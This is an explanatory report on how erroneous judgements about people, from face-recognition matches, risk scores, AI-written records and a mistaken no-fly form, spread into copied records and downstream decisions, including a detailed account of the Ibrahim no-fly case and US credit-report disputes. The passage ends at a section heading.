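# Correcting AI errors about people after they have spread to other systems and records

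## How a mistaken AI judgement becomes many records

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence to make judgements about people. Police use it to identify people on video, and probation services use it to estimate how likely a suspect is to reoffend. The judgement goes into a record, other organisations copy the record, and officials act on the copies. If the judgement was wrong, correcting the first record does not correct the copies. Someone has to find them, persuade the organisations that hold them to change them, and review the decisions that followed.

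*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of some real thing in a database. This fits a face match well enough, since the man in the video either is or is not the man whose name the software returned, but it fits a forecast badly, because nobody can look up the true value of a 37 per cent chance of reoffending. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes many AI outputs as statistically informed guesses in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), and accepts that a system need not be right every time to comply with the law on accuracy. A score can therefore be mistaken because the inputs or the arithmetic are wrong, or because the person is one of those for whom the guess fails even when both are right.

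### Four kinds of judgement

An identity match is a finding that two pieces of data, usually two photographs, belong to the same person. In 2025 police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran photos from suspects' fake IDs through face recognition software, got Angela Lipps of Tennessee as a possible match and passed the result to the neighbouring city of Fargo. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had sent in the surveillance photos as well. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reported in September that Lipps had spent more than five months in custody and was suing for $10 million. By December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s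 $10 million suit* (2026).

A risk score is a number, or a band such as "high", for how likely someone is to do something. Until February 2026 Dutch probation officers used a thirteen-question tool called OxRec whenever they advised a court, and the country's justice inspectorate found, in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, that the software had, among other faults, swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners ever since its introduction in 2018. The inspectorate's simulations put about 21 per cent of results for general reoffending in the wrong risk band, roughly two-thirds of them too low. (OxRec is a weighted sum of answers, a long way from a chatbot, but the inspectorate classes it as a high-risk AI system under EU law.)

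Category labels such as "diabetic", "vexatious complainant" and "gang member" sort people into classes. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reported that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to diabetic eye screening after an AI tool called Annie wrote Type 2 diabetes into a summary on his medical record. A health service representative blamed a member of staff who had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

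Language models also write text into files, such as case notes drafted from recorded conversations. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about such tools. The charity CARE (2026), summarising the institute's research, described false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official care records. Interviews can establish that this happens, but not how often.

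### One flag, five things to correct

In an invented case, a benefits agency runs a fraud model over all its claimants every month. In March the model gives one woman a score of 0.91. The agency flags anyone who scores 0.90 or above, so it flags her, although all her claims were honest. The flag goes to a fraud register that several public bodies share, to a debt collector and to a housing authority, which refuses her a tenancy in April. In June the agency accepts that it was wrong and deletes the flag.

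The source record is the agency's own entry, where it first stored the mistaken judgement. The register, the collector and the housing authority are recipients. Each holds a downstream copy, which is the same judgement stored in another system and taken from the source or from another copy. If the collector's software also moves her into a "pursue first" group because of the flag, that creates a derived record, a new entry computed or written partly because of the mistaken judgement. It may not contain the word "fraud", so a search for the flag could miss it.

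Derived records can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after face recognition software falsely matched him to a suspect and a restaurant employee picked his photo out of a lineup. Dillon's lawsuit, which the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes from his side, challenges that lineup. Face recognition tends to return people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the lookalike among random faces is likely to choose him. If that is right, the software's mistake led to a second piece of evidence, the witness statement, which would remain even if the match were deleted. The prosecutor later dropped the charges and the authorities erased the arrest record, but Dillon's mugshot was still online in June 2026.

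Decisions need separate treatment because deleting the flag does not reverse them, so the woman still does not get the flat. It can also be impossible to tell which decisions an error changed. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that nobody could establish in retrospect whether faults in the OxRec algorithm had changed probation officers' advice, let alone court rulings. She wrote that the advice always rested on a human judgement, which no one can reconstruct afterwards.

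Finally, the mistake can spread to trained models. If the agency trains next year's fraud model on this year's flags, the new model will learn from the woman's case as an example of fraud. Removing the influence of her case may require machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had been absent or correct.

### Push, pull and the one-off export

Data moves between systems in two main ways. In a push, the source sends updates to the recipient, on a schedule or whenever something changes. In a pull, the recipient fetches the data when it needs it.

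Whether a push carries a correction depends on the feed's design. If the agency sends the register its complete list of flags every night, the register drops the woman when her name is missing from the June list. But many feeds contain only new and changed entries, to save time, so a deleted entry may not appear. The register then keeps the flag until the agency sends an explicit instruction to remove it. A push can also fail without anyone noticing. Digital Health's *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* (2025) describes a purely clerical fault in England, dating back to 2008. GP practices left some patients' registrations incomplete, their details never reached the screening systems, and 5,261 people got no invitation to routine screening.

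Staff who pull an entry from the source system when they need it see the current version. But they tend to save what they find, and the saved copy does not update when the original is corrected.

A one-off export is a spreadsheet, letter or report that leaves the source once and has no connection through which it could receive later changes. The entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register explains that probation officers put OxRec results in an appendix to the report that goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge, so repairing the software does not change the appendices already sent.

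In the invented case the three recipients got the flag by different routes, and the agency's deletion in June reaches them differently.

| Holder | How the flag arrived | What the entry contains | After the deletion in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | Its own model, March | Score 0.91, threshold 0.90, date, model version | Gone |
| Fraud register | Nightly push from the agency | "Fraud risk: high", date | Gone only if the feed carries deletions |
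| Housing authority | Pull from the register, April, saved in the tenancy file | "On fraud register" | Stays until somebody looks again and edits the file |
| Debt collector | One-off spreadsheet, March | Name and "suspected fraud" | Stays |

Information can also fail to get back to the agency it came from. In WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, the chief, David Zibolski, says his detectives first interviewed Lipps only in December because the county had no easy way to tell the police that it was holding someone on their warrant. As a stopgap, officers now read the jail's booking roster every day to see if they recognise a name.

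### What copying strips away

Real records lose detail as they are passed on, much as the entries in the table's third column do, and the confidence figure is usually the first thing lost. Dillon's arrest followed a match with a similarity score of 93 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. That score measures how alike two images are on the algorithm's own scale, not the probability that they show the same man. A search through a large enough collection of photos can turn up several strangers who score that high, so the figure needs careful interpretation even when it is passed on. A recipient who gets only a name can't tell how close the match was.

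OxRec converts percentages into bands. "High" starts at 50 per cent for general reoffending and 30 per cent for violent reoffending, so the word could mean either when it is copied into another file without its scale. The band also doesn't show how close the person was to the threshold. For general reoffending, the inspectorate's simulated errors averaged 4.9 percentage points where the tool scored people too low and 6.2 where it scored them too high. An error of that size can move somebody at 48 per cent into a different band but leave somebody at 40 per cent in the same one. The probation service's software displays the percentages beside the bands, but anyone who copies only the band loses them. In the invented case, nobody at the housing authority could know that the woman was over the threshold by only 0.01.

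The date goes missing too. OxRec's forecasts cover one and two years, so a "high" rating from 2019 had expired by 2021, but an undated label looks current for as long as it stays in a file. Once the probation service fixes the formulas, readers will also need to know when an officer ran the tool to tell whether the result came from the faulty calculation or the corrected one.

The most damaging loss is probably the record that a machine made the inference. Zibolski said of the result from West Fargo that "it's not an identification, it's a potential suspect". Yet PPC Land reports that a Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, which reads like a person's own comparison. In the case of Randal Reid, which ended in a $200,000 settlement, Biometric Update found that the affidavits behind the warrants cited "a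 credible source" and never mentioned face recognition. A Washington Post investigation, quoted in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*, found that officers' reports often credited "investigative means" or a human witness for identifications that came from software. A judge or defence lawyer who reads such a report has no reason to ask how the software works.

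The London diabetes case went better because the false entry still carried the words "generated by Annie AI". When the patient and a nurse went through his record together, he realised from those words where the diagnosis had come from. The ICO's guidance tells organisations to mark inferences as guesses, to record their provenance and the AI system that produced them, and to add a note if an inference later proves to rest on bad data or a flawed system. Provenance, which database specialists also call data lineage, is a record of where data came from, how it changed and where it went. The ICO's guidance is under review following a change in UK law in 2025.

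### Human error, and what AI changes

The best-documented cases of errors spreading from record to record began with human mistakes in paperwork. Just Security's *What the No Fly List Teaches Us About Big Data* recounts how Rahinah Ibrahim was put on the US no-fly list because somebody checked the wrong box on a form. Disputes over credit reports, the other large body of evidence, mostly concern ordinary mistakes in lenders' and bureaus' files.

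People usually made mistakes in the AI cases too. Fargo's detectives made a wrong assumption. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the faulty predictions came from the way the software was set up locally, without the original developers. The London practice called its mistake a one-off human error. Another health service worker, unimpressed by that explanation, told Nolan that such mistakes were "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That objection is sound, since a reviewer who has to catch every false diagnosis will eventually miss one. In any case, a feed passes on a model's mistake in the same way as a clerk's, so the lessons about copies from the older cases should largely hold for AI.

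A wrong tick on a form harms one person, but an error in an AI system can affect everyone it assesses. OxRec's swapped formulas went into every calculation for more than seven years, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) puts the number of calculations at about 44,000 a year. CARE reports that 85 British local authorities use AI transcription for social care. In English healthcare, TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* counts 27 products that write up consultations, with the checking left to whoever happens to read their letter carefully. The ICO warns that the amount of personal data in AI systems will strain correction procedures that organisations designed for smaller amounts.

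Another difference is that a model can repeat its error each time it runs, whereas a clerk who ticks the wrong box does not usually tick it again every month. When the benefits agency's model runs again in July, it gives the woman 0.91 again if nobody has changed the inputs or the model, and a new flag goes to the register.

There is also often no document to check. In Ibrahim's case a person could look at the form and see the wrong tick, but a score of 0.91 has no such form behind it. Zibolski, who has banned his force from using West Fargo's matches, said of that system, "We don’t know how it’s run or how it’s overseen." Unless somebody kept the recording, an AI-written case note may be the only account of the conversation. OxRec was an exception. Its formula is public, and the probation service had kept the program code and its version history, so the inspectors could compare the code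 with the formula. They found, for instance, a weight of 0.512 for drug problems where the published figure was 0.571, and could show that it had been there since 2018. A claimant whose score comes from a commercial model with a secret formula cannot make that comparison.

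## The Ibrahim no-fly case: one wrong form traced for ten years

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was working on a doctorate at Stanford University in November 2004 when an FBI agent put her on the no-fly list by mistake. She sued in January 2006, and the case went to trial in December 2013, the first trial over the no-fly list. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), written by Judge William Alsup, traces the history of her records almost list by list. The original error was human, made on a paper form that fed a set of linked government databases.

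The terrorist watchlist, then called the Terrorist Screening Database, is the main US list of known and suspected terrorists. It feeds lists that other agencies run. Airlines may not carry people on the no-fly list, while people on the selectee list may fly after extra screening. CLASS is the State Department's database for vetting visa applicants. IBIS and TECS are border databases at the Department of Homeland Security, and two further lists, TUSCAN and TACTICS, are used to share entries with Canada and Australia.

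| Date | What happened | Terrorist watchlist | Other lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | An FBI agent fills in the nomination form backwards | On | No-fly, IBIS |
| 2 January 2005 | Police arrest her at San Francisco airport; she comes off the no-fly list | On | Selectee, CLASS |
| 31 January 2005 | The State Department revokes her student visa | On | New warning in CLASS |
| December 2005 | She comes off the selectee list | On | Canadian and Australian lists added |
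| 10 February 2006 | A government agent asks for her removal from every list | On | No change on record |
| 18 September 2006 | She comes off the terrorist watchlist | Off | Not in the trial record |
| 2 March 2007 | She goes back on, with no reason on record | On | Not in the trial record |
| 30 May 2007 | She comes off again | Off | Not in the trial record |
| 20 October 2009 | The government nominates her under a secret exception | On | CLASS, TECS |
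| 14 December 2009 | The State Department refuses her a visa | On | CLASS, TECS |
| December 2013 | Trial; government lawyers disclose a second visa refusal | On | CLASS, TECS |
| 14 January 2014 | The court orders a search of all the lists | On | CLASS, TECS |
| 15 April 2014 | Five agencies file sworn declarations of compliance | On | CLASS, TECS |

### Six boxes

The form had a box for each of six lists: CLASS, IBIS, no-fly, selectee, TUSCAN and TACTICS. Agents were supposed to tick the lists that the person should stay off. Special Agent Kevin Kelley misread the form and ticked the four lists he wanted Ibrahim on, which were CLASS, selectee and the two foreign lists, TUSCAN and TACTICS. He left no-fly and IBIS blank, so he mistakenly requested that she be put on those two lists and kept off the other four.

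The appeals court later reproduced the blank form in a ruling on legal fees, which the US Department of Justice has published with the earlier decisions in the case. According to a note on the form, if the agent ticked nothing, the subject was added to all appropriate databases. That is a strange default for a list that can get people arrested, since an agent could have listed someone just by skipping the boxes in a hurry.

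On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport with her fourteen-year-old daughter, on her way to present her research at a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from a hysterectomy and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Then a homeland security inspector told her she was off the list. The next day somebody at the airport told her she was back on it or still on it, but the airline let her fly with a red boarding pass that marked her for extra screening.

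The government corrected the no-fly list at about the time of Ibrahim's arrest, but nobody told Kelley. He learned of his mistake in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, and even then he did not check his old files to see whether he had listed other people the same way. The appeals court thought he probably had. An agent who misreads the instructions can repeat the mistake on every form, and taking one person off one list does not correct the records of the others.

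Other entries were bad too. Alsup cited a 2007 Justice Department audit that found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent of 105 watchlist records, all of which had got past the quality checks. When the government reviewed the whole no-fly list between July 2006 and January 2007, it decided to cut the list from 71,872 records to 34,230. Those figures cover every sort of problem, and nobody has counted how many came from misread forms.

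### Names travel, evidence stays

After the attacks of September 2001, the government set up the Terrorist Screening Center to keep a single terrorist watchlist and export it to other databases. The FBI runs the center with staff from several agencies. Each watchlist entry has settings for which databases should receive it, and a computer sends the name to them. These "customer" databases, as the government calls them, are the recipients, and their entries are the downstream copies.

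The watchlist shares a person's name without the evidence against them. TIDE, a companion database run by a separate body, the National Counterterrorism Center, holds the secret material. *Jung Declaration*, a sworn statement about the watchlist, explains that keeping the two databases apart makes it easier for agencies to share names. But an official who reads an exported entry learns only that somebody suspects the person, and has to ask another agency why. For visas, the State Department has a procedure for collecting what other agencies know, including secret files, and advising the consular officer.

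CLASS, the visa database, also takes entries from several sources: State Department staff, the terrorist watchlist and TECS. Removing a name from the watchlist therefore does not remove an entry that State Department staff wrote.

From 2004 to 2007 each agency had its own threshold for listing people. Officials later adopted a common one, "reasonable suspicion", which required specific facts that, with sensible inferences, justify suspecting a person of involvement in terrorism. This was an internal policy that the executive branch could change or make exceptions to by itself.

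### A visa revoked because a file was open

On 3 January 2005, the day after the arrest, one official in the State Department's visa office emailed another about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including Ibrahim's. The revocations were based on entries in the FBI's file of violent gangs and terrorist organisations, the file Kelley's form belonged to. The sender complained that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information".

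After a long round of missed calls to the Terrorist Screening Center and the FBI, the visa office's official had learned that the only way to find out why the FBI was investigating these people was to call the agent on each case. The office had no time for that, and in the official's experience agents did not call back promptly, if they called at all. So the office would treat the opening of an investigation as "a prima facie indicator of potential ineligibility", enough on its face to cast doubt on a person's right to a visa.

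This misunderstands the role of an investigation, which an agent may open because he does not yet know whether there is anything to find. The visa office treated that uncertainty as a reason to act, and on 31 January the State Department revoked Ibrahim's visa. The revocation certificate referred to "information" that had come to light since she got the visa. The trial record does not show what that information was.

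The State Department then put a new entry into CLASS to warn any consular officer handling a future application that she might be inadmissible on terrorism grounds. That entry was a derived record. It came from the FBI's interest in her, but it was the department's own warning, about a legal question that Kelley's form had not covered. An officer in Kuala Lumpur who read the entry could not have known from it that it stemmed from an investigation whose basis the visa office had failed to discover. Deleting the FBI's entry would not have removed it. The visa office also keeps the papers behind a revocation until the applicant is ninety and has gone ten years without applying.

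Even the official who handled the revocation thought the case against her was weak. When the head of the consular section in Kuala Lumpur asked about it in February, the official replied that there was "law enforcement interest in her as a potential terrorist". That was enough to revoke a visa but was not a finding that she was ineligible. The idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", when she applied again. The official guessed that she was "probably issuable", meaning she would probably qualify for a visa.

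When Ibrahim went to Kuala Lumpur airport in March 2005 to fly back to Stanford, nobody had told her about the visa decision. She wanted to finish her doctorate and see a supervisor who was very ill, and her ticket had cost about a month's salary. The airline would not let her board. One ticket agent told her to wait for clearance from the US embassy, and another mentioned a note beside her name about calling the police to arrest her. The embassy's letter about the visa came in April.

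### Off, on, off, on

Ibrahim asked the Transportation Security Administration for help that March, using a form that predated today's redress programme. Almost a year later, the agency replied that it had modified records wherever a correction was warranted, but it did not say whether one had been warranted in her case. Meanwhile, in December 2005, she was removed from the selectee list and, around the same time, added to the Canadian and Australian lists. The government gave no reason at trial.

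Two weeks after she sued, an unidentified government agent filled in another form asking for her removal from all the lists, because the FBI had closed its case and there was "no nexus to terrorism". Although this form was clear, her name stayed on the terrorist watchlist until September, more than seven months later, and the trial record does not show whether the recipients also removed it.

The government put Ibrahim back on the terrorist watchlist in March 2007 and removed her again in May. The March entry may have been a reinsertion, meaning that a deleted entry returned, perhaps from a system that still had the old one. It may equally have been a new nomination that was later withdrawn. The US District Court for the Northern District of California could not establish the reason for either change, or which recipients were told of them. Ibrahim's lawyers had by then spent years extracting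 documents from the government, and a person with only a complaint form would have had no chance of finding out.

The 2009 entry, by contrast, was deliberate. Ibrahim had applied for a visa to attend proceedings in her own case. In October, three weeks after her embassy interview, the government nominated her to the terrorist watchlist under an exception to the reasonable-suspicion rule. It accepted that she did not meet the rule, and claimed that the exception and its reasons for using it were state secrets. This time her name went only to CLASS and TECS.

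It is publicly known that exceptions exist. Jung acknowledges in a declaration that the terrorist watchlist includes some people whom the government does not class as known or suspected terrorists, and the contents page of the *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013) has an entry for exceptions to the usual standards of evidence. The trial did not reveal which exception the government used for Ibrahim.

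### What the wrong ticks caused

The government conceded that the form, filled out backwards, put Ibrahim on the no-fly list and in IBIS, and that the no-fly listing led to her arrest. It also conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

The rest is harder to attribute. Kelley wanted Ibrahim on the selectee list, CLASS and the two foreign lists, so she would have been on them even if he had filled in the form correctly. A selectee listing leads to extra screening like that she received on the way to Hawaii. The form as he completed it should have kept her off both the selectee list and CLASS, yet she was on both after the arrest. Alsup's findings do not explain how. Somebody may have worked out what Kelley meant, or her name may have been added by another route.

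Alsup wavered about the visa revocation. In one passage he listed it among the "suspicious adverse effects" that followed the supposed correction. In another he wrote that the only concrete harm to Ibrahim came from the mistake on the form and from later secret information, which seems to leave little room for the revocation. The emails point to the investigation as the cause. The visa office acted because the FBI had a file on her, and the FBI would have had that file even if Kelley had ticked the right boxes. Correcting the form would therefore not have prevented the revocation, though calling the agent might have.

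The judge's finding on the 2009 and 2013 visa refusals was firmer. He read the secret material in private and wrote that it was different from Kelley's mistaken nomination and would, if accurate, justify refusing the visa. Ibrahim could not see the material and so could not dispute it, and nobody outside the government can check whether any of it grew out of the FBI's earlier interest in her. Still, the judge found no link between the material and the form, even though he was plainly angry with the government.

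Ibrahim's elder daughter, Raihan Mustafa Kamal, a US citizen, was due to fly in from Kuala Lumpur for the trial, where her mother's lawyers had listed her as a witness. On 1 December 2013 homeland security officers matched her to a terrorist watchlist record in a category for people who might be inadmissible to the country, which cannot apply to a citizen. Within six minutes the border agency noticed that she appeared to be a citizen, but an email went to Philippine Airlines anyway. Its text only recommended that the airline call a government office when she checked in, but its subject line included the words "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST", and according to the appeals court the airline did not let her board.

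Officials corrected the terrorist watchlist on 2 December, the day of the flight. The US Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance with Court's January 21, 2014 Order* (2014) includes a letter dated 3 December, valid until the end of the month, that Ibrahim's daughter could show airlines to confirm that they were allowed to carry her. By then the trial had started, and her mother's lawyers chose not to reopen it for her evidence. Alsup called the episode a government error that officials had corrected quickly. He also gave it as one reason to doubt that the government had cleared up the effects of the 2004 mistake, although his findings do not connect her record to Kelley's form.

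### Ten databases and an oath

Alsup ruled that the government had denied Ibrahim due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, and that its vague reply to her complaint had not remedied this. He ordered it to search all its terrorist watchlists and records, and named ten of them: the terrorist watchlist, TIDE, the FBI's terrorist file, CLASS, TECS, IBIS, the Canadian and Australian lists, and the no-fly and selectee lists. Wherever officials found Kelley's mistaken designations, they had to remove them or add a correction "in the same paragraph" telling readers not to rely on the designations for any purpose. They had to finish by noon on 15 April 2014, three months later, and swear to what they had done with each list.

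The government had argued that it had already dealt with the mistake. Alsup accepted that this might be partly true, but he pointed out that correcting the terrorist watchlist and TIDE would not have automatically removed data already exported from them. The State Department maintains CLASS separately, so if the bad entry had reached CLASS in 2004, it could still be there. He compared the problem to "a bad credit report that will never go away". If the records were already correct, he added, "no harm will be done in making sure again".

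Annotating an entry is useful when an agency needs to keep its files intact. Putting the note in the same paragraph makes it hard to read or copy the accusation without the correction, which a separate memo at the back of the file would not do. Alsup also barred officials from relying on what Kelley had meant to do, because he had never put it on the form. They could nominate Ibrahim again if they did it properly, so the order did not protect her from a new listing.

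The judge could be this demanding because the facts were so simple. In a footnote, he called it an easier case than some because the government admitted the mistake and could reveal it without exposing sources or methods. Harder cases would involve people whom officials had listed deliberately, based on information those people had never seen. Someone disputing a risk score would usually be closer to their situation than to Ibrahim's.

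The order left two gaps in dealing with copies of the error and their consequences. First, its operative paragraph covers references to Kelley's mistaken designations. The State Department's warning in CLASS, written after the department revoked the visa, might not have mentioned those designations, so an agency could arguably have obeyed the order and kept the warning. Elsewhere, Alsup wrote that the relief reached "any ongoing effects" of the error, which would support a broader reading. The second gap concerned records abroad. The order told US officials to search the two export lists, but what Canada and Australia had done with the entries never came out because the government had declined to answer questions about it.

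### What the agencies filed

The government did not appeal. On 15 April it filed the US Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance with the Court's January 14, 2014 Order* (2014), with certifications from five officials: Brenda Atkinson for the FBI, Clayton Grigg for the Terrorist Screening Center, Luke McCormack for the Department of Homeland Security, Margaret Cooperman for the State Department and Timothy Goyer for the National Counterterrorism Center. Each certification is three to seven pages long. *FBI tells Dr. Ibrahim she's not on the "no-fly" list* (2014), from Papers, Please!, a website that campaigns against travel controls, reports that they revealed something about how the databases fit together but nothing about the criteria for putting people on the lists. An oath gives an official a strong reason to look carefully, but it does not prove that the search found everything,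 and the order provided for no outside check.

Ibrahim learned from the other papers what she had been asking about for years. A letter from the FBI confirmed that she was not on the no-fly list. An airport inspector had told her the same thing in 2005, but Papers, Please! calls the letter the first time the government had officially told anyone their status. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence had both sworn that telling her would harm national security. In the first version of the order that the court released, reproduced by Lawfare, the words she was entitled to hear were redacted.

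She also learned the two grounds in immigration law on which the State Department had refused her visas: that she had engaged in terrorist activity, and that she was the spouse or child of someone inadmissible on such grounds. The order had required this disclosure because the 2009 refusal cited a long section with nine grounds, beside which the consular officer had written "(Terrorist)". Alsup had already pointed out that a person can fall under some of the nine without being dangerous. That may explain the spouse-or-child ground, but the finding that she had engaged in terrorist activity is very hard to reconcile with the government's concession that she had never been a threat.

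The full text of the findings became public a day later. Papers, Please!'s *Decision in first “no-fly” trial finally unsealed* (2014) said the passages the government had wanted to keep secret added relatively little new information about the case. Those passages did include the dates when Ibrahim was added to and removed from the lists.

### Thirteen years of lawyers

The agencies had three months to search their databases, but getting a court to order the search had taken eight years and two appeals. One appeal was over whether a foreigner who had left the country could sue. Ibrahim gave evidence in London because she could not enter the United States. The government used 26 lawyers, who spent at least 13,400 hours on the case. During pretrial questioning of witnesses, it made more than 200 objections and instructions not to answer. It did not admit until May 2013 that the no-fly listing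 had been inadvertent.

McManis Faulkner, a firm of seventeen lawyers, represented Ibrahim without pay. It hoped to recover its fees under a law that makes the government pay a winning opponent's lawyers unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The firm asked for about $3.63 million. Alsup reviewed the case stage by stage and awarded $419,987. Among other things, he refused fees for work on the discrimination and free-speech claims, which he had never needed to decide. He had praised the lawyers' work, but he harshly criticized their bill. At one point they filed 255 pages of objections, though the limit was ten.

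On 2 January 2019 eleven judges of the appeals court threw out the award. They held that a court must assess the government's position as a whole, and that a claim does not count as lost just because the judge did not need to decide it. They ruled that the government had not been substantially justified in defending the no-fly listing, and told Alsup to reconsider whether it had acted in bad faith. A finding of bad faith would lift the usual cap of $125 an hour on legal fees. Three of the eleven dissented in part, and would have left the question of justification to Alsup, who had managed the case for twelve years, and kept his finding that there was no bad faith.

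Most of that money was not spent on tracing records, so the case is a better guide to what a person may have to spend before anyone agrees to search than to what a search of ten databases costs. Few people wrongly flagged by a computer could find a firm willing to work for years on those terms.

Ibrahim still could not return to the United States. On 14 April 2014, the day before the five agencies filed their declarations, the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur refused her another visa. The order gave her the right to apply for a waiver, which the consular officer had wrongly failed to mention in 2009. But it did not oblige anyone to grant one, and Alsup thought no court could review the decision. By then she was dean of her faculty in Malaysia and worked with American colleagues over Skype. When the appeals court ruled in 2019, she had been out of the United States for fourteen years, and the judges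 still did not know why the FBI had taken an interest in her.

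## Getting an error admitted: how credit-report disputes work

Anyone who finds a mistake in a US credit report can demand a free investigation, for which the law allows about a month. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers needed eight years to make the government search her records. Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports on them. Three of these companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, cover the whole country. The *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement between Equifax and its federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports that Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month.

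The errors are mostly old-fashioned. In a government survey quoted in the FTC and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), people most often said they filed a dispute because the report contained somebody else's information. Software contributes to this, though. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, a June 2026 paper from the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers, explains that the bureaus will attach a record to a person when only seven of the nine digits of the Social Security number match. This automated identity match can go wrong much as a face match does.

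### From a letter to a two-digit code

Suppose a man finds his brother's unpaid credit card on his credit report. The bank once gave him a spare card on the account, but he never signed for the debt. He sends the bureau a one-page explanation and a letter from his brother.

The bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher (the lender, debt collector or other body that supplied the entry). It must pass on everything relevant that the man sent. In practice, an employee sums up his page in one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a line of text, on an electronic form. The form goes to the bank through e-OSCAR, a system Equifax owns jointly with three other bureaus.

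In 2006 there were 26 dispute codes, including "Not his/hers". The bureaus' trade association gave regulators the full list but would not let them publish it, fearing that "credit repair" firms would use it to get accurate debts removed. Some furnishers told the FTC and Federal Reserve Board that 30 to 40 per cent of the disputes they received came under catch-all codes such as "other". Nearly two decades later, the menu for disputing an entry on Equifax's website covered less than a quarter of its codes. Staff who took disputes by phone or post could use the full set, but Equifax's procedures steered them towards the most common and vaguest codes.

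The bank investigates and replies with a two-digit code meaning that the entry is right, needs changing or should be deleted. The form has no space for the bank to describe what it checked. The bureau then keeps, changes or deletes the entry. All this must happen within 30 days, or 45 if the man sends more information during that time, and he should get the result in writing within another five business days. If the bank orders a correction, e-OSCAR also sends it to any other nationwide bureau that got the entry from the bank, so one admission can correct three copies. No part of Ibrahim's case went this smoothly.

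If the bank does not reply in time, the bureau must delete the entry, because the law requires it to remove or change anything that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that nobody can verify. The no-fly form had the opposite default, so a blank put the person on every list.

In April 2004 furnishers answered 54 per cent of disputes within a week, and even consumer groups had few complaints about the time taken, so speed has not been the main problem. Most disputes in early 2004 ended with the entry changed or deleted: furnishers had the bureaus change it in 54 per cent of disputes and delete it in 18 per cent, and in another 6 per cent it was deleted because the furnisher missed the deadline. Furnishers confirmed the entry in the remaining 22 per cent. But as the trade association pointed out, a change may only replace last month's balance with this month's, and a deletion after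 a missed deadline doesn't show who was right.

### Checking a record against itself

When the code "Not his/hers" reaches the bank, a clerk brings up the account and compares the name, address and date of birth. They all match, because the man did have a card, so the clerk replies that the entry is correct. But the bureau's entry is a downstream copy of the bank's file, which is the source record, so a match proves only that the copying worked. If the bank's file wrongly lists the man as a borrower, this check will confirm the error every time.

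The law requires a reasonable reinvestigation from the bureau, and courts have read the same standard into the furnisher's duty, so whether such a check is good enough depends on what "reasonable" means. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a woman told a card issuer that she was not jointly liable for an account. The company checked its computer system but not underlying documents such as the application. A jury found this unreasonable, and the appeals court agreed.

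A year later, in *Westra v. Credit Control of Pinellas*, a different appeals court accepted a check of name, address and date of birth. Westra was a victim of identity theft, but the bureau had not told the furnisher. *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026), an article that sets out the law from the industry's side, cites a 2026 ruling that a furnisher may investigate less if it receives only a vague description. The choice of code therefore affects how thoroughly the bank has to investigate. A bureau that reduces a page of explanation to "Not his/hers" weakens the man's legal position as well as his argument.

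Bureaus have their own duty to check disputed entries. In *Cushman v. TransUnion* (1997), the court held that a bureau warned of possible fraud could not just repeat what the creditor told it. The court considered whether the bureau had reason to doubt its source, and weighed the cost of checking against the harm a false entry might do. Under that test, a bureau should check a disputed bankruptcy more thoroughly than a misspelt street name.

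A 2025 settlement with Honda's finance arm involved a misleading source record. According to *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update* (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026), the company let customers postpone car payments during the pandemic and promised to keep reporting them as up to date, but then reported them as late. A clerk who checked a dispute against the payment history would have seen missed payments but not the promise, which was the evidence of the error.

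### One person in five

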